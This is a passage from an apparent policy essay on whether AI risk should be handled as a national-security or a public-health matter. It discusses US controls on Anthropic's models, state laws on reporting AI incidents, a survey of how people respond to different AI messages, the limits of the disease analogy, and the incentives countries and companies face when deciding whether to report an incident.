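On 2 June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of such models. Companies can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency runs the tests, which are classified, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, and Forlini (2026) reported that only selected companies would know its contents. However, the order rules out compulsory licensing,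 as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. The review therefore involves security agencies and much secrecy, but no emergency power.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government went much further. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its model with added safeguards. Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The Harvard Law Review describes the letter as a "secret letter issued without warning" that effectively withdrew a technology worldwide.

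This comes closest to securitization of anything the US government has done about AI. The government changed its behaviour and justified the change by citing a threat, as Floyd's test requires. The letter also stretched the existing rules. The Commerce Department had previously controlled transfers of technology, but now it claimed control over who could use a model. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agencies reviewed the decision, and that the official in charge of export controls told a House committee they didn't have to.

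It fits the 1998 definition less well. Officials cited national security in general terms but did not publicly claim that the nation's survival was at stake, and they did not seek any audience's acceptance beforehand. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An ordinary political response also followed fairly quickly. Sam Liccardo, a member of Congress, wrote to Lutnick with questions within a week. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again.

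Floyd's condition that the actor be sincere is hard to check. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic and had put the company on a national security blacklist. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Miami Herald cites a person close to Anthropic who said officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The order may still have been a response to a real danger, but the government has published too little for outsiders to judge.

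The affair also makes the voluntary review look less voluntary, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight has a strong reason to cooperate. On the day Lutnick eased the order, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

### Reporting laws and proposals for stronger powers

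State legislatures have taken a very different approach. California's law on the largest AI developers, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

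These laws are regulation, even though they address catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company that reports late faces a fine, a stronger penalty than a government faces for breaking the IHR. The laws also involve some secrecy, since California exempts the incident reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised summaries.

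State AI laws may not last unchanged. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some of them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine such an override with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) thinks the Congress elected in November wants stricter rules but would have to get them past a presidential veto.

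On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI. Under his proposals, the government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

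Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells predicted that AI would probably have to be securitized before the government could register, monitor and control all powerful systems. Amodei's proposal partly supports their prediction, because it appeals to fear of hostile states. But he is asking a legislature to write the powers and their limits into law beforehand, which Lutnick's letter did not do. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains that an earlier bill Anthropic circulated would let the government block a model only above the thresholds California uses, 50 casualties or $1 billion. The government would also have to convince a court that the danger was imminent. Safety advocates thought this too weak, and they may be right, but a power that needs a judge's approval is very different from emergency rule.

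On the same day as Amodei's essay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he calls for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, which Britain will chair in 2027. It would have four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
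- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham used the language of existential threat to ask for something close to what Corry calls riskification. He also had the AI Security Institute publish its letter to him, which warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A body with "security" in its name thus made its warning public, while the American government did not publish its framework.

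### Which messages move people?

A health framing could weaken security politics only if it changed what some audience would accept. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

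They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Participants saw each message about three times on average, alongside different ones. This method forces people to choose, whereas in an ordinary survey they can call everything important.

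Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and did best among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's summary, it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but this is slightly overstated, since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Mental health, the theme closest to a health framing, also did poorly. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could make a theme look weak. Here, a message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real accounted for much of the poor result. Without it, participants picked mental health as best about as often as they picked it as worst.

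The test ranks messages against each other but cannot show how many people each would persuade, so a message about extinction could persuade many people and still come last. The researchers also did not check whether anyone signed or wrote anything. People in their focus groups worried about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Security messages can look much stronger when people don't have to choose. The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* cites a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents were concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could exploit advanced AI. The institute supports Trump, and few people would say such a list didn't concern them. Both results can still be true, because someone may fear foreign attackers but be more willing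 to sign a petition about jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the first international AI safety summit, then rose in August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They hope that public anger over such cases will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and liability, which would also help against catastrophes. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

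That hope depends on governments following the public. In 2026 the White House acted after seeing what Mythos could do to computer security, and no popular campaign about jobs or children had demanded it. Only a small number of officials had to accept that there was a threat, and a survey of voters is weak evidence of what would persuade those officials.

The survey also did not test a full public health framing. Its messages on mental health described a harm to health, but did not present AI as a problem to handle with epidemiologists' methods. In a proper test, researchers would describe the same danger, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, to some people as a threat to the nation and to others as a public health problem. They would then ask both groups, ideally including officials, whether they would accept secrecy, emergency powers or cooperation with China. No experiment of this kind seems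 to have been published, though a small one could easily have escaped notice. The Italian study of war metaphors during COVID-19 found no general effect, so a single paragraph about AI might not have much effect either.

### Where health and security agencies already meet

Biological weapons offer some evidence of what happens when health agencies help control a security risk. Since 2010, the US health department has issued guidance on how companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen their customers and orders. The CDC and the Agriculture Department license laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens, while the FBI checks the people who work with them. A health agency helps run these restrictive controls every day without declaring an emergency.

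AI has brought more agencies into this work, because a capable model might help an untrained person make a weapon. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction became involved. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing of AI models for biological and other risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

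Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use biological risk as their main example of a national security measure that also protects other countries. If one government makes AI developers limit what their models can do in biology, or tightens screening of DNA orders, terrorists everywhere have fewer options. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons out of self-interest and only later negotiated a treaty banning them. The precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The treaty had no inspections that might have exposed the expansion.

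Judging by the pathogen rules, involving a health agency might make controls on AI more predictable, though it would not make them mild or fully open. A laboratory can read the requirements for working with anthrax and apply for approval before it starts, whereas Anthropic learned of its new licence requirement three days after releasing Fable 5. This advantage comes mostly from having a settled procedure, since security agencies can also write clear rules, as they did with the chip controls, and health agencies can act abruptly, as the CDC did with its Ebola travel ban.

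## How far does the comparison between disease and AI hold?

Health agencies already help to control dangerous pathogens, so they have an obvious interest in AI models that could help someone make one. Most other AI dangers have nothing to do with microbes, so a health framing of them depends on a comparison. Critics of health security can turn the same comparison into a warning:

1. Health problems tend to become security issues when they are unfamiliar, spread fast, cross borders, endanger rich countries and have scarce remedies, even if health agencies are in charge.
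2. AI risk has these features.
3. AI risk will therefore probably become a security issue too, even if governments describe it as a public health problem.

### Testing the warning

The claim about health problems describes a rough tendency. It rests on a handful of cases, and the list of features came from those same cases, so most of them unsurprisingly fit the list. Even so, HIV and antimicrobial resistance fit poorly.

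If speed, fear and scarcity would have pushed Ebola and bird flu into security politics whatever officials called them, then health framings are much less to blame. A health framing may be too weak to keep AI in ordinary politics, but this argument gives no reason to think the framing would make things worse.

An experiment on crime suggests that such a framing might have only a weak effect. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors in technology policy, describes a 2011 study in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a virus put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health, but a majority of them still preferred law and order, though a smaller one than among those who read about a beast. A similar shift on AI could decide a close vote in a legislature, but it would hardly change the mind of an official who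 has just seen a model break into a government network.

AI risks differ in whether they have the five features. The warning fits companion chatbots badly, because they harm lonely teenagers gradually and the companies that run the chatbots can change them. It fits well with an AI-assisted attack on hospitals in ten countries, which would be sudden, international and unfamiliar, and which few people would know how to stop.

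RealClearWorld's opinion article *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) rejects a comparison between AI now and COVID-19 just before it spread, because hardly anyone was talking about the virus then, whereas AI risk is already the subject of bestselling books. This is a fair point about public attention, but people can discuss a danger for years and still find it unfamiliar when it arrives, as they did with pandemics.

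Another difference is that health ministries had handled epidemics for generations before security officials took an interest, whereas AI is already subject to export controls and classified tests. A health framing would therefore have to move part of AI policy out of security politics, and the disease cases offer little evidence on whether that can work.

### Outbreak rules and their counterparts in AI

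Notification has the closest counterpart in AI governance. Like the IHR, the new American state laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models set deadlines for reporting serious events. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the code's deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. But these rules make companies report to a regulator, whereas the IHR make governments report to WHO, which has no equivalent for AI.

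National rules are also patchy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what kind of harm triggers it, when it is due, and what the penalty is for failing to report. Most of the provisions it found name a recipient but leave the trigger or the deadline undefined. Only three set both a deadline and a penalty, and two of those came from the EU. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that human rights law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Even if they are right, that duty is too general to specify what a ministry must report or by when.

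Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, borrowed a more specific idea from the IHR, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox immediately, however many people fall ill. They would likewise escalate three kinds of AI incident before anyone is hurt. These are when a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and when a developer loses control of a model. They read California's law as treating a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

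In a test of eight criteria for classifying AI incidents, five of the ten incidents qualified for an international response, two for an alert, and three for neither. One of those three involved military targeting and was excluded because the criteria follow existing laws that exempt military AI. A reporting system based on these criteria could work smoothly and still miss the incidents most likely to frighten a rival government.

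The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause and were harder to apply to harms that build up slowly. At the peak of one incident, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, but no single image would have seemed serious enough to report. Gomez and colleagues handled this by counting related incidents together. For harms that never stop, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users, they suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud every month and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. Epidemiologists treat seasonal flu in much the same way, so the comparison with disease holds well here.

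Sample sharing is harder to match in AI. A virus sample lets foreign laboratories design tests and vaccines. For AI, the nearest equivalents are the prompt that defeated a model's safeguards, a record of what the model did, or access to the model itself. A prompt or a record is fairly easy to share, though it may show other people how to repeat the attack. A model's weights are the company's most valuable property, and sending them abroad would spread the model that caused the problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a similar difficulty in the history of nuclear safety, where more complex technology required more trust between the two sides because each risked exposing secrets.

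Software patches, safeguards and defensive AI tools correspond to medical countermeasures. AI defences may run short as vaccines did, even though a patch can be copied for everyone at almost no cost, because some defensive tools also help attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that finds security flaws, to only some organisations for this reason, and they had a head start in protecting themselves. Rich countries that kept vaccines for themselves could argue only that their own citizens came first, because sharing a vaccine doesn't help anyone spread disease. A government that keeps a model like Mythos from foreigners also has a real safety reason, which will make hoarding easier to defend and harder to recognise.

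Medical stockpiles have no good counterpart in AI. Software does not run out or expire in a warehouse. A country could keep spare computing power or offline backups for its hospitals, but these are closer to emergency generators than to doses of vaccine. Governments also accumulate advanced chips, but mostly to build AI.

Travel bans resemble two AI measures. A country can block a foreign service, as Italy did with ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over data protection. It can also stop its own technology from going abroad, as the United States did with chips and briefly with Anthropic's models. Unlike a travel ban, which is meant to keep out a danger, an export control is meant to preserve a country's advantage. Neither AI measure does much about stolen weights that people have already copied. No rule like Article 43 of the IHR requires a government to show that its AI restrictions are proportionate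 to the risk.

### Where the differences lead

Unlike a virus, AI comes from companies that regulators can identify and give orders to. A government can require tests before a model is released, much as it can tax cigarettes and put warnings on the packet. This difference favours dealing with AI through ordinary politics. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* treats the Grok incident as a case study in missing international coordination, yet xAI could have stopped the images on its own on the first day. Governments lose some of this control once anyone can download a model, as with the deepfake software that Abraham and colleagues studied.

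The comparison with tobacco is less reassuring about the companies. Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that American cigarette executives met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies act very differently, talking so much about possible future risks that present ones get less attention. Some of those warnings may be sincere and correct. The tobacco treaty could keep the industry out of health policy because independent doctors had the evidence, but much of the evidence about AI is in the companies' own records, so regulators who shut the companies out would know much less.

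Governments also want advanced AI. Apart from the makers of biological weapons, nobody benefits from cholera, so countries can cooperate against it without giving anything up. Limiting AI, however, may reduce a country's income and military strength. Hatz writes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A Chinese official might read an American proposal on AI safety in the same way. This demand for AI is probably the most important difference between AI and disease, and it pushes AI towards security politics whatever terms people use for it.

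AI incidents are also easier to hide than most outbreaks. Ebola patients turn up in clinics, sometimes in another country's capital. When a model misbehaves during testing, only a few employees may know, and the only record may be a log file. Secrecy is therefore a bigger problem for AI, and reporting depends more on what the developer expects to gain or lose.

People will also look for someone to blame for an AI incident. Officials usually assume that an epidemic is natural until they see evidence of an attack, but an AI incident always involves a developer, often a user, and possibly a foreign government. The players in Dark Winter had to be told that a hostile state might be responsible, whereas officials facing a large cyberattack would suspect one immediately.

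### How to judge the analogy

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2020) used the early response to COVID-19 to examine the hope that AI will become powerful gradually, so that institutions can learn from smaller problems, notice warning signs and agree in time that the danger is serious. Governments had all three opportunities with COVID-19. They had dealt with SARS, Western countries had at least a month's notice from China, and experts had warned for years of a coronavirus outbreak. Most governments still failed to stock up on masks or build testing capacity, and in March 2020 some people were still comparing the virus with flu. Krakovna concluded that without better institutions, gradual progress might not be much safer than a sudden jump.

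In a later comment on the post, Krakovna criticised the Omicron travel bans but added that governments had generally reacted faster to new variants than to the original virus. This suggests that governments can improve with practice, at least when new dangers resemble earlier ones.

Krakovna's comparison holds despite most of the differences between viruses and software because it is about how institutions respond to warnings. The most obvious difference is that developers can decide not to release a dangerous model, whereas nobody can rule out new diseases. Governments also had weeks to make decisions about COVID-19 and may have years to make similar ones about AI, although the White House had much less time than that after Mythos.

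*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, an online essay, compares the dangers themselves and finds the differences much more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens attack human bodies, which change little and which doctors increasingly understand. AI could do harm through computers, power grids, markets, courts or elections, few of which are built to withstand an attack. The essay's claim that nobody receives reports of AI incidents is out of date, since California and the EU now have bodies that do. Its point about the many routes of harm still holds, and is a strong reason not to expect anything like a vaccine for AI.

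Both pieces can be right, because they use the comparison for different purposes. Hatz also found a range of purposes in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Many of the works did not need the two technologies to be alike, though critics often dismiss the analogy because they differ so much. Some borrowed concepts, some used nuclear history as a warning, and others used it to show that governments had once seriously considered very ambitious plans. Most of the lessons from health security are warnings, so they require less similarity between disease and AI than a plan for a "WHO for AI" would.

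Rejecting analogies altogether is difficult. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that inherited models produce contradictory AI policies, and proposes treating AI as a new kind of actor alongside states, companies and individuals. That proposal is itself a comparison. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, calls the comparison between AI and nuclear war misleadingly simple and proposes a comparison with nuclear winter instead.

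The Institute for Law & AI recommends asking what features an analogy highlights, whether it describes them well, what it obscures, what other analogies were available, and what each would mean for policy. The disease analogy highlights spread, early detection and the shared interest in stopping an outbreak. These features fit stolen models and flaws in widely used software reasonably well. The analogy obscures the profits from AI and governments' desire to have it, which the tobacco and nuclear analogies make clear.

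A metaphor can affect policy for a long time if an institution grows up around it. The US military came to call the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea. The Institute for Law & AI links this to a larger military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. Likewise, a health framing of AI might matter most because of which agencies could use it to claim a role in AI policy.

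### Who would report an AI incident?

There seems to be no clear case yet of a country being punished for reporting an AI incident, so this example is fictional. Engineers at a company in Arland, a mid-sized country, discover that criminals have stolen the weights of the company's model, Osprey, and are using it to break into hospital networks. The company tells its government, which warns other countries the next day and sends them details that help their hospitals block the attack.

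Within a week, several larger countries block every AI service from Arland, and one suspends chip sales to it. Patients sue the company, using its own report as evidence. A month later, investigators abroad find that the same criminals had stolen two other models earlier in the year, and that nobody had checked for the thefts. Arland is in the position South Africa was in after it reported Omicron. The bans also do little good, because the criminals have their own copy of Osprey and do not need Arland's services.

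Other countries will take note. Leaving conscience aside, a developer or government does better by reporting only if

cost of reporting − help received < chance of discovery × cost of being caught hiding it

Suppose reporting costs $100 million in lost business and lawsuits, being caught in a cover-up would cost $300 million, and reporting brings no help. Reporting then pays only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. If other countries offer help worth $40 million, the threshold falls to one in five. If legal protection also cuts the cost of reporting to $60 million, it falls to one in fifteen. The figures are invented, but they show why legal protection and help matter most for incidents inside a laboratory, where the chance of discovery is low.

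Several sources propose protecting those who report incidents. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Abraham and colleagues want this protection to take the form of "safe harbor" rules. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which is about India, suggests shielding companies from liability when they report in good faith and giving them access to anonymised findings from the whole industry. International aviation rules already require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. The protection should cover the report and not the harm, because otherwise a careless company could escape its victims' claims by reporting the incident first.

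Arland's government would need something more, because other governments caused its losses. An agreement could require any emergency restriction to cover only the affected model, rather than everything from the reporting country, and to expire after a month unless new evidence supports it. Governments have often ignored Article 43, so they could easily break such a promise. Automatic help, such as engineers, patches and early access to defensive tools, is probably more dependable, because the reporting country would receive it before anyone had time to argue about bans. The seasonal influenza network similarly rewards countries for sharing.

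The chance of discovery also matters. Whistleblower protections and outside evaluators inside companies would make discovery more likely and silence riskier. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, reported from a 2025 meeting in Athens that incidents come to light too late and that it is hard to give people good reasons to disclose them.

AI incidents can be reported and contained without using the language of health. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes round-the-clock phone lines, named contacts and rapid containment as a security measure, citing American nuclear plants, which must report incidents within 1 to 24 hours depending on severity. A health agency could run almost the same system, but a security agency is more likely to classify the reports, and a foreign hospital with a weakness described in one of them might never hear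 of it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems work better when everyone who reports has an interest in reducing the risk, or when there are safe harbours. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, apply similar reasoning to the two leading AI powers, drawing on public health as well as nuclear and cyber policy. They recommend a voluntary channel, run by civilian agencies and used routinely, for malfunctions, loss of control, theft and misuse by criminals or terrorists. Attacks that one state blames on another would be handled through other channels. China already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics in its national emergency plan, so the subject would not be new to its officials.

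Existing hotlines give some reason for doubt. Karson and Koh note that calls between Washington and Beijing went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision in 2001. The defence line needs 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, so it would be useless in a fast-moving cyberattack.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government in Arland's position would want to know what happens after an alert before deciding to send one.
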